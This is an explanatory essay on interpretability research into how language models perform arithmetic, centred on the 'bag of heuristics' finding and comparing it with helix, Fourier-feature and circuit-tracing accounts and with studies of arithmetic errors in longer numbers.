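# What Yaniv Nikankin's "bag of heuristics" finding implies about how language models generalize

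## What the arithmetic study did and found

Most large language models pick up some arithmetic while learning to predict text. It is hard to tell how they do it from their answers alone, because different methods can produce the same correct answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of four models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of simple rules. Each rule is only partly reliable, but their small contributions add up to an answer.

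Yaniv Nikankin, the paper's first author, is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, advised by Yonatan Belinkov. Nikankin works on interpretability, which tries to find out what computations trained neural networks carry out. The paper came out in October 2024 and appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

Nikankin and colleagues wanted to decide between two accounts of how language models do arithmetic. In one, the model learns an algorithm during training, a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. Column addition with carrying, for example, works for any two numbers. In the other, the model memorizes sums from its training text and recalls them. An algorithm would let the model generalize, which means getting right answers on inputs that were not in the training data, while memorized sums would not.

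### Four models and a narrow kind of sum

The study covers Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) None of them had extra training on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to find the mechanism that ordinary training on text produces, and a model with extra arithmetic training might have developed a different one.

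Every prompt consists of a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign, as in "226 - 68 =". The model processes this as four tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it reads 226 as one unit rather than three digits. Both operands range from 0 to 300, and Nikankin and colleagues left out any problem whose answer takes more than one token, which removes negative results and large products. Division ignores the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 counts as 11. Because each answer is one token, the model has to produce it in a single step, without writing down intermediate work.

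The models differ widely in accuracy. Llama3-8B gets 97 percent of additions right, 96 percent of subtractions, 84 percent of multiplications and 92 percent of divisions. Pythia-6.9B gets only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right, and GPT-J is about as weak. Both score higher on division (75 and 64 percent), but half of the division prompts have the answer 0. Nikankin and colleagues mapped the mechanism using only prompts that a model answers correctly, so their account covers a minority of cases for the two older models. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Llama3-8B.

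### Finding the circuit

Llama3-8B processes a prompt in 32 layers. At each token position it keeps a running state, a long list of numbers that every layer adds to. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, whose thousands of neurons work on each position separately. A neuron switches on for certain inputs and adds a fixed vector to the state. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the last position into logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the most likely answer.

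To find the parts that matter for arithmetic, the authors used activation patching, which means swapping activity from one prompt into the processing of another. Take "226 - 68 =", with the answer 158, and "21 + 17 =", with the answer 38. They first ran the second prompt and stored the output of every component. Then they ran the first prompt, but replaced the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the stored one. If the head has nothing to do with arithmetic, the model still answers 158. If it matters, 158 becomes less likely or 38 more likely. The score for each component is the average of two relative changes:

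E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is a probability before the swap, and P\* is the same probability after it. A swap that doubles the probability of 38 and halves the probability of 158 scores 1.

The first feed-forward layer adds numerical detail to each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. Only a few attention heads matter, and each copies information from one earlier position to the last one, the equals sign. A head in layer 2 carries the operator, one in layer 16 the first operand, and one in layer 15 the second. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then work on the combined information at the equals sign.

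A separate test points to the same place in the model. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read the answer from the model's running state at each layer and position. The classifiers were highly accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on.

The components that came out of this search form a circuit, the small part of a model that does most of the work on one task. To check that it really does most of the work, Nikankin and colleagues turned to ablation: they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic prompts, which wipes out any information about the particular sum. They then took the logit of the right answer and divided it by the highest logit of any token, a ratio they label NL. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives:

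F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

"Nothing" stands for a model in which averages replace every component. If that model had an NL of 0.5, the circuit 0.98 and the whole model 1, the faithfulness would be 0.96, which is the average Nikankin and colleagues report over the four operators. Addition, subtraction and division need six attention heads each, while multiplication needs 20 and reaches only 0.90. The measure is a stand-in for accuracy and slightly overstates it, because a right answer that comes a close second to a wrong one still gets nearly full marks.

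Up to this point, the circuit included entire feed-forward layers, each with roughly 14,000 neurons. Nikankin and his colleagues then repeated the patching one neuron at a time and found that very few neurons had a sizeable effect. In the second half of the model, faithfulness stays high when only the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, about 1.5 percent, are kept and the rest are replaced with their averages. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, so the researchers then studied a separate circuit for each of the four operators. Each circuit has 3,200 top neurons, 200 in each of 16 layers.

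### The rules that neurons carry

For each of these neurons the authors plotted how strongly it activates for every pair of operands. Many of the plots show patterns that a person can recognize. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for instance, activates strongly for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. This is a heuristic in the paper's sense, a rule that ties a numerical pattern in the input to a set of plausible answers. Going through the plots by eye, the authors arrived at five types:

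- **Range.** An operand or the result falls within an interval.
- **Remainder.** An operand or the result leaves a given remainder on division by a small number. One multiplication neuron responds to multiples of 13, and the ten numbers that it promotes most strongly (585, 936, 546 and so on) are all multiples of 13.
- **Digit pattern.** A number fits a template, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
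- **Identical operands.** Both operands are equal. In subtraction such neurons promote the answer 0.
- **Multi-result.** The neuron promotes two to four unrelated results, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. The authors defined this type for division only.

Some of these heuristics are direct. The neuron's activity depends on both operands, and the vector it adds to the running state raises the logits of fitting answers. Nikankin and coauthors checked this with the logit lens, which converts a neuron's vector directly into scores for tokens. Other heuristics are indirect and depend on a single operand. Knowing only that the second operand is 68 does not narrow down the result of a subtraction, and the vectors of these neurons often encode features that later layers use, rather than answers. One neuron in the paper's running example activates when the second operand leaves a remainder between 5 and 25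 on division by 50, as 68 does (the remainder is 18).

Nikankin and colleagues had 3,200 neurons to sort for each operator, so they automated the process. For a given neuron and a given rule, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", their procedure lists all the prompts that fit the rule, k in total, and the k prompts for which the neuron is most active. For direct heuristics, it ranks prompts by the neuron's activity multiplied by the logit that the neuron's vector gives to the right answer, so that the ranking reflects how much the neuron helps. If the two lists share at least 60 percent of their prompts, the neuron counts as carrying the rule. One neuron may carry several rules.

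The procedure found a match for 91 percent of the top neurons, though only among categories that people had drawn up beforehand. That figure also depends on the cut-off of 0.6, which Nikankin and his colleagues set by hand to balance false matches against missed ones, because no independent record exists of what each neuron does. The cut-off is fairly lenient, since a neuron that just meets it has four in ten of its strongest prompts outside the rule.

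### One sum worked through

None of these rules can answer a question alone, but several together can. For 226 − 68 = 158, suppose that four rules apply: the result lies between 150 and 180, is even, ends in 8, and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first rule leaves 31 candidates, of which 16 are even. Three of those end in 8 (158, 168 and 178), and only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The range rule and the "ends in 8" rule come from neurons that Nikankin and colleagues show for this subtraction. The other two are illustrative.

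The model does not strike candidates off a list, however. It adds up scores, which works more like a vote, and a number that fails one rule stays in the running. If each rule gives one vote to every number that fits it, some of the totals look like this:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 (÷ 3) | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
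| 178 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 152 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 188 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | no | no | 1 |

The correct answer, 158, wins by one vote. It would tie with 168 and 178 without the remainder rule. Removing the "even" rule would not change the result, because every number that ends in 8 is even.

Real neurons are messier than this. They contribute different amounts, and the numbers they promote don't fit a pattern exactly. For example, the procedure matched one multiplication neuron to results between 150 and 180. Its top three numbers are 170, 162 and 171, but its top ten also include 16, 17 and 785.

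Neither of the study's two initial accounts fits this picture well. Column subtraction starts with the units, borrows from the tens, and continues in a fixed order to a result that is always right, whereas the votes in the table could come in any order and can produce a wrong winner. A store of memorized sums does not fit either, because operands from 0 to 300 allow 90,601 additions, far too many for 3,200 neurons to handle with one neuron per sum. Each rule covers many sums that share a pattern. Belinkov (2025), in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a short talk on the field, described the result as "kind of in between" memorization and generalization.

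### Switching the rules off

A neuron could activate for results between 150 and 180 without affecting the model's answer. To rule this out, Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation tests on the labeled neurons.

In one experiment, Nikankin and colleagues set to zero all the neurons matched to a heuristic, one heuristic at a time. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. On the fitting prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. The drop was largest for addition, where accuracy ended at 56 percent on fitting prompts and 86 percent on the others. The gap was much smaller for multiplication, with 80 percent accuracy on fitting prompts and 89 percent on the others.

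Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy did not fall further. Some neurons don't activate on prompts they should cover, and other heuristics still support the right answer, as "ends in 8" makes up for the loss of "even" in the table. One weakness of the test is that the procedure picked these neurons because they were active on the fitting prompts, so removing them would be expected to do more harm there than elsewhere.

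The other test starts from an individual prompt. "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used the operands and the right answer to identify which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched them. For comparison, it switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that do not apply. Switching off the matched neurons lowered accuracy far more than switching off the comparison neurons in Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the gap was smaller in the two older models. In a repeat of the test on training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matched neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

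This is better evidence for the bag of heuristics. The comparison neurons also belong to the arithmetic circuit, so the damage does not simply come from disabling important neurons, and the labels alone were enough to predict which neurons a given sum would need. It also fits the intact model's mistakes, in which the neurons push the right answer slightly too weakly.

### The same neurons in words and code

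All of these experiments used bare calculations such as "226 - 68 =", and the neurons might have been specific to that format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the classification method to Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, posing each calculation in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that came near the top in all three. In Llama-3-8B, this left between 733 and 803 neurons per operator. Switching off these shared neurons quickly degraded the model's performance, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

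The researchers then collected problems that the model solved in code or as word problems but got wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activity may well carry the answer, so the experiment doesn't explain why the model failed. It does show that these neurons largely determine the model's answer, regardless of the question's format.

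The rule labels were less consistent across formats than the neurons. Naganna and colleagues could label all 733 shared neurons in multiplication, but only 594 of 784 in addition and 424 of 768 in division. On average, 31 percent of the shared neurons kept exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats. Chance would give 1 to 5 percent, so the labels reflect more than chance, but most of these neurons match a somewhat different set of rules when the same problem is written in another format.

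## Why a collection of heuristics generalizes only in part

Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism "somewhere in the middle" between a robust algorithm and memorization, because the model has memorized rules rather than sums. In the November 2025 talk, Belinkov suggested that the same may be true of language models "beyond arithmetic", but presented no experiment to support this.

### How memorized rules cover new sums

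One example is the neuron that responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. With operands up to 300, 4,216 different subtractions have a result in that range, and 143 of them have the result 158. A model that learns the rule from some of the 4,216 can apply it to the others. The rules about the result that favor 158 for 226 − 68 also favor it for 231 − 73, even if 231 − 73 never appeared in the training text.

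In the worked example, the two remainder rules, "ends in 8" and "leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3", would hold for results of any size. Together they fit every thirtieth number, including 128, 158 and 188, and the range rule then picks out 158. But a range rule covers only its own stretch of numbers. A model would need more than 30 ranges of this width to cover 0 to 1,000, and none of them would help with a result near 5,000. Column subtraction needs no extra rules for larger numbers, because the same single-digit differences and borrowing step work for numbers of any length.

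Even within the familiar range, the rules do not guarantee any particular answer. Without the remainder rule, 158 ties with 168 and 178 as the answer to 226 − 68, and small contributions from other neurons determine which one the model outputs. If it outputs 168, the answer is wrong by 10 but still fits the other three rules.

### Why some sums fail

Llama3-8B is usually right on these small numbers, but an algorithm would make no mistakes. Even in addition, the model's best operation, it gets 3 percent wrong, or about 2,700 sums. Size alone does not eliminate errors, since the larger Llama3-70B gets 99 percent of multiplications right but only 73 percent of divisions.

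Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. The bag might contain too few rules for some problems, or the rules might be there but work badly. A rule could work badly because its neuron doesn't activate on a problem that fits the rule, or because the neuron's vector gives the right answer a low score. To test these explanations, they randomly sampled 50 prompts that the model answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong.

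Nikankin and colleagues first counted the heuristic neurons whose rules matched each problem. The problems the model got wrong had more of them on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the right answer. This total was slightly higher, on average, for the problems the model got right. They concluded that the errors occur mainly because the neurons raise the right answer's logit too little. In the worked example, the model would have a neuron for the remainder rule, but the neuron would add little or nothing to the right answer's logit on this prompt.

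The difference in how much the neurons add to the correct answer's logit is small, and so is the sample. A model gets a sum wrong when another number has a higher logit, but the researchers did not total how much the same neurons added to the logits of wrong answers. They also tested no operands above 300. Their analysis therefore explains some of the errors within that range but does not measure how the mechanism fails outside it.

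A model that gets a sum wrong may still encode the correct answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of models adding three-digit numbers. The probes recovered both the model's output and the correct answer, whether or not the two agreed. A similar detector predicted with over 90 percent accuracy whether the model's answer was right. These results are better explained by heuristics that promote the correct answer too weakly than by missing knowledge, although a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

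The errors sometimes resemble the 168 in the example, wrong in one respect and right in others. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7 percent of those cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one, meaning both were even or both were odd. Guessing would give 44.4 percent, since four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right digit's parity. The model's wrong answers were also only 1.1 percent off on average. It is as if rules for parity and rough size had held while another rule failed. However, Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models for such rules. The effect was also weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, though those last two got most of the problems wrong, which may have hidden any pattern.

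### What happens with longer numbers

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, is the broadest test of addition with numbers far above 300. The team asked leading models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer. Each model got 100 random problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 in total. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually computed the sum with a short program, and failed when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

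This confirms that generalization is partial, but the errors don't look much like missing heuristics. Two kinds of error account for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted by a few digits. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. There is no reason to expect a vote among rules about whole numbers to produce this error, which looks more like the result of a column procedure that starts from the wrong place.

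The way a model splits up numbers seems to contribute to its errors. GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, with any one or two leftover digits at the end, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, the shift was most often three digits. The Gemini models, which appear to process one digit at a time, typically misaligned them by one digit.

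The other kind of mistake is the "close carry". The model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Bie and colleagues compared these errors to independent coin flips. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it solves a sum that contains n of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of all columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. If p, the chance of an error at each close carry, is 1 percent, a model would get 86 percent of such sums right. For several models, this formula came close to the observed pattern of first errors, though some models were more reliable at the last close carry than it predicts. On this account, a long sum is harder mainly because it has more chances for error. The same step usually works at every position, which is broader generalization than a separate rule for each range of numbers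 would give.

But ordinary carrying is no harder when a column totals 10 than when it totals 14, so the step is probably something else. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) attributes such errors to a shortcut in which models look only one digit ahead for a carry. Language models write a number from left to right, so a digit can depend on a carry from digits they have not yet worked out. In 345 + 257 = 602, a model that writes one digit at a time has to account for a carry from the tens column to write the 6. The tens digits add up to 9, so that column carries only because 5 + 7 in the units gives an extra 1. A model that looks only as far as the tens digits misses this, and if it assumes no carry, it writes 5. This shortcut is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, but it applies at every position in a number, unlike a neuron for results between 150 and 180.

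Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, trace similar errors to noise. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and analyzed its internal activity as it wrote each digit. In their account the model keeps a running estimate of how much is coming in from the right:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. If those totals are 14 and 11 and nothing follows, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. A little noise doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 0.98 it can push the estimate past 1 and create a false carry. The model's errors were mostly off by one and clustered where Φ was close to a whole number. As in three-digit addition, probes could still read the correct digit from the model's activity when it wrote a wrong one. Wen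 and colleagues used such signals to correct some of the errors.

If this account is right, these failures come from imprecision in one structured calculation rather than from a missing rule. But when Bolton and colleagues applied it to two-digit multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B, it predicted the error rate worse than a flat average did.

None of this directly contradicts the original study. Nikankin and colleagues looked at answers that a model produces as a single token, while a 50-digit sum takes many steps. They also warned that models that read numbers one digit at a time, as the Qwen models do, might work differently. A model could use a bag of heuristics for each three-digit group and something closer to a procedure for joining the groups, although none of these studies has tested this.

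A November 2026 experiment, reported in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), shows what full generalization would look like in a similar network. An AI agent wrote an exact addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, which it could run only on numbers of up to 12 digits. In each of ten separate attempts, the finished procedure solved all 100 test problems at every length up to 30 digits. Both unmodified and after ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material, the larger model lost accuracy as the numbers grew. Networks of this kind can therefore hold an addition algorithm that works well beyond the lengths tried during its construction, although ordinary training had not produced one.

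### Multiplication as a series of shortcuts

The evidence closest to the original finding comes from multiplication. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers and measured accuracy on each digit of the answer. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95 percent of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10 percent. This U-shaped pattern appeared with 6,480 training examples and persisted with ten times as many.

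Deng and colleagues explain the U-shape by how much of the problem each digit of the answer depends on. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the final 2 follows from 8 × 9 = 72 alone, and 40 × 30 = 1,200 is enough to suggest that the answer starts with 1. The 7 is harder because it depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried over from 72. To measure this, they set some of the input digits to zero, multiplied what was left, and counted how often a given digit of the answer was still correct. Two input digits are always enough to get the last digit, but no small selection works well for the middle digits, so the scores follow the same U-shape as the models' accuracy.

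In the 2026 journal version, Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn simple shortcuts first and add more complicated ones as training continues, rather than learning the multiplication algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The neurons that implement the final model's heuristics appeared gradually, and at each checkpoint those already present accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' total contribution. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that models settle on simple strategies early and then keep reinforcing them.

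Of the later studies, the one by Deng and colleagues supports the "bag of heuristics" reading most directly, but its evidence is still indirect. They inferred the shortcuts from accuracy and did not identify neurons that implement them. The middle digits of a product combine the most partial products, so a correct procedure with occasional errors would also be least accurate there. Their models were also trained specifically on multiplication, unlike those in the original study.

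The same researchers found that a model multiplies more accurately when it writes out intermediate steps. Accuracy rose from 73 percent without steps to 86 percent with standard long multiplication and 98 percent with Egyptian multiplication, which breaks the problem into eight easier steps. When each step involves only a few digits, rules that use so few are reliable enough.

The training objective matters too. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely at multiplication under standard training but reached 99 percent accuracy when researchers also trained it to predict the running sum at each step. So at least some of the failure comes from the standard training objective, and a small network can learn a better solution.

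### The same rules in a new format

A model can also generalize across ways of asking a question. Naganna and colleagues found heuristic neurons that are active across symbolic problems, word problems and Python code, which is evidence that the rules are not tied to one format.

The model's accuracy varies more with the format of a problem than its neurons do. Of 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama-3-8B solved 97 percent when they were written as code, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent as word problems. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, the figures were 73, 21 and 48 percent. An exact algorithm would give the same result in every format once it had the two numbers.

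Copying these neurons' activity between formats repaired most failures. This fits the original study's failure analysis, which found that the neurons needed for the right answer were present but affected the output too weakly or in the wrong direction. All three formats used the same small numbers, so the results show that the rules carry over to new wording, but not whether they carry over to larger numbers.

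The rules may be more orderly than the word "bag" suggests. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found evidence of separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. Looking for heuristic neurons inside these circuits, they found one for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. They suggest that the heuristics may be rough, single-neuron versions of steps in a digit-by-digit calculation. Such a units rule would apply to every number, whatever its other digits. They call the result preliminary because it rests on a limited inspection of individual neurons.

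## Whether there is a clean algorithm to find, and what that means for interpretability and safety

Many neurons in the arithmetic circuit encode rules that a person can understand, but together the rules don't form any textbook method. If these rules are all there is, researchers should expect to find understandable parts in a network but no overall procedure that anyone would write down. But the rules could also be how a more regular calculation looks when examined one neuron at a time. The best evidence for this possibility comes from studies of how models represent numbers.

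### Numbers as positions on dials

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied a version of GPT-2 with extra training on addition. Fourier features are parts of a model's running state that rise and fall in regular waves as a number increases. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates even from odd, one that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit, and a very long one gives the number's rough size. They found that the feed-forward layers mainly used long waves to approximate the answer, while the attention layers mainly used short waves to work out remainders. A model trained on addition without earlier training on text used only the long waves and was less accurate.

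That paper came out four months before the "bag of heuristics" one, in which Nikankin and colleagues called the Fourier result significant but "only a partial view", because it covered only addition, in a model with extra arithmetic training. They wrote that many other features also contribute to the answer, as do heuristics that rely on all these features. So they accept that the waves exist and regard them as features that the heuristics use.

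In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* strengthened the case for a real algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without extra arithmetic training. The first two models were also in the original study. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the heuristics result in a single sentence, as a claim that models use heuristics "rather than a definite algorithm", but conclude that models trained on general text "naturally learn to implement complex mathematical algorithms".

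In their account, a model stores a number *a* as nine values:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C maps these values into the model's running state. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, and the *a* at the front stretches the circles into a helix.

Each circle works like a clock dial. On the dial with ten positions, 36 sits at 6 and 59 sits at 9. Moving 9 steps on from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95. On the dial with a hundred positions, the same addition ends at 95, and the plain number distinguishes 95 from 195. A standard identity gives the position of the sum from the positions of the two operands:

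cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

Researchers had earlier found this "Clock" algorithm in one-layer networks trained only on addition around a dial.

To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the state for a different number. This raised the logit of the correct answer to the new sum by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-value helix fit still raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

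They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two operands' helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough to solve 80 percent of the problems. The inputs to these neurons varied in waves with the same periods as the dials, and replacing the real inputs with fitted waves kept roughly three quarters of the performance.

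In Nikankin and colleagues' plots, a neuron that follows a wave could look just like a heuristic. If it peaks whenever the sum is at 8 on the ten-position dial, it fits the rule "the result ends in 8". Other rules are harder to explain this way. A wave with a period of 100 that is high between 150 and 180 is equally high between 50 and 80, so the wave alone can't explain a neuron that responds to only one range. Some remainder rules involve division by 3, 7, 11 or 13, and none of the four dials repeats at those intervals.

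The helix also fits some operations better than others. It did well on subtraction, but it did worse than the general-purpose summary on division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5. For multiplication, it raised the correct answer's logit in GPT-J by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the summary. This supports the reply that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism.

Even for addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, so the use of the trigonometric identity remains a hypothesis. The sum's helix also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. The two studies are hard to compare directly because most of the neuron-level evidence for heuristics comes from Llama3-8B, a close relative of the model where the sum's helix had the least influence,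 while the neuron-level evidence for the Clock comes from GPT-J.

### Two pathways in Claude

Anthropic found a similar division of labor in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a more readable replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. The replacement is made of 30 million "features" that often stand for recognizable concepts. They then traced how these features influence one another on a given prompt.

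For 36 + 59, the features form two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit from a memorized table of single-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the right answer without carrying a 1, as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

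Lindsey and colleagues themselves call these pathways heuristics, but two modules, one for rough size and one for the exact remainder, are more orderly than a bag. A similar split appears in the long and short waves in GPT-2 and in the range and remainder rules in Llama3-8B. The best reason to think that the heuristics for addition have a common structure is that three groups found this split using different methods.

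The model also uses the last-digit table in text that isn't written as a sum. The feature for "6 plus 9" became active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. It effectively does this by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

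Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but its internal activity showed the same two pathways as before and no carrying. They explain that the model learns to describe its methods by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to add through a separate process. A model's own description is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses an algorithm.

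Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their diagram of two pathways may look tidy partly because of what they left out.

### What counts as an algorithm

Part of the disagreement is about a word. Range and remainder rules would be an exact method if every rule were reliable. In the worked example, the two remainder rules together fit only every thirtieth number. The same holds for any last digit combined with any remainder on division by 3, a result known as the Chinese remainder theorem, so a range of exactly 30 numbers always leaves a single answer. (The range from 150 to 180 is one number too wide, because 150 and 180 would tie.)

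Covering every result from 0 to 1,000 this way takes 47 rules: 34 for ranges, ten for last digits and three for remainders. If each rule gave one vote to every number that fit it and none to any other, the right answer would get three votes and every other number at most two. The order of the votes wouldn't matter. Such a system would always be right within its range, so it would be an algorithm in the usual sense, even though it isn't the method taught in school.

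An algorithm, like a bag of heuristics, can therefore lack a fixed order. Nikankin and colleagues emphasize reliability when they contrast the model's errors with the "theoretical robustness of a genuine algorithmic approach". The neurons they identified miss some of the problems they should respond to and promote some numbers that don't fit.

The Clock also falls short of that standard. In the helix study, GPT-J got only 80.5 percent of additions right, although both numbers were below 100 and the prompt included instructions. Kantamneni and Tegmark use "algorithm" to mean the form of a calculation, which a model can carry out imprecisely.

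A neuron that responds when the result of a subtraction ends in 8 already depends on both operands, so part of the subtraction has to happen in that neuron or before it. The heuristics account describes which patterns the neurons respond to and which answers they promote, but it explains less about how a neuron detects a pattern in the result. The Clock is a proposal for how this detection works.

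Some evidence suggests that the heuristics share a source. At some layers of GPT-J, the nine-value helix of the sum captured the state at the last position better than a general-purpose summary with 27 values. Such a compact description would be unlikely to work this well if the heuristics had unrelated origins. For addition, many of them are probably readings of one regular representation of numbers. For multiplication and division, where the helix explains less, a bag of heuristics is still the better description.

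### What the labels leave out

Nikankin and colleagues warn that interpretability researchers often impose human abstractions on models, and they count their own heuristic types as an example. They also tested for these types only at set intervals, so a neuron that responds when the second operand is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200". A neuron whose response follows a wave would get the label of whichever range, remainder or digit pattern it most resembles. So the labels alone can't rule out a more regular underlying structure.

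About 9 percent of the top neurons for each operator, or nearly 300, matched none of the heuristic types, and the researchers saw no clear pattern when they inspected them. These neurons might follow rules that nobody has thought to test, or no simple rule.

The choice of models also matters, because all four read several digits as one token, whereas the methods taught at school work on separate digits. To use such a method on 226, these models would first have to recover the 2, the 2 and the 6. Nikankin and colleagues were therefore looking for a textbook algorithm in models that were poorly placed to learn one. Kantamneni and Tegmark add that a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which reads each digit separately, must need extra steps to combine the digits.

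Nikankin and colleagues suggest a method that finds a model's abstractions without relying on human categories. The features in the Claude study partly meet this goal because they come from training rather than a list, but people still named and grouped them.

### What an audit would have to check

The arithmetic paper makes no safety argument, although an AI alignment grant from the funder Open Philanthropy helped pay for it. It suggests only that the finding "could apply to additional reasoning tasks". It also cites concurrent work on a small model, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, that appears to use many heuristics.

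The result still bears on one hope for interpretability, that researchers could understand a model well enough to verify that it is safe. If a behavior came from a single procedure, an auditor could check the steps once and trust the conclusion for every input. If it came from a bag of heuristics, checking each of the many partial rules would not be enough, because the auditor would also have to check how their contributions add up in each case. Nikankin and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves.

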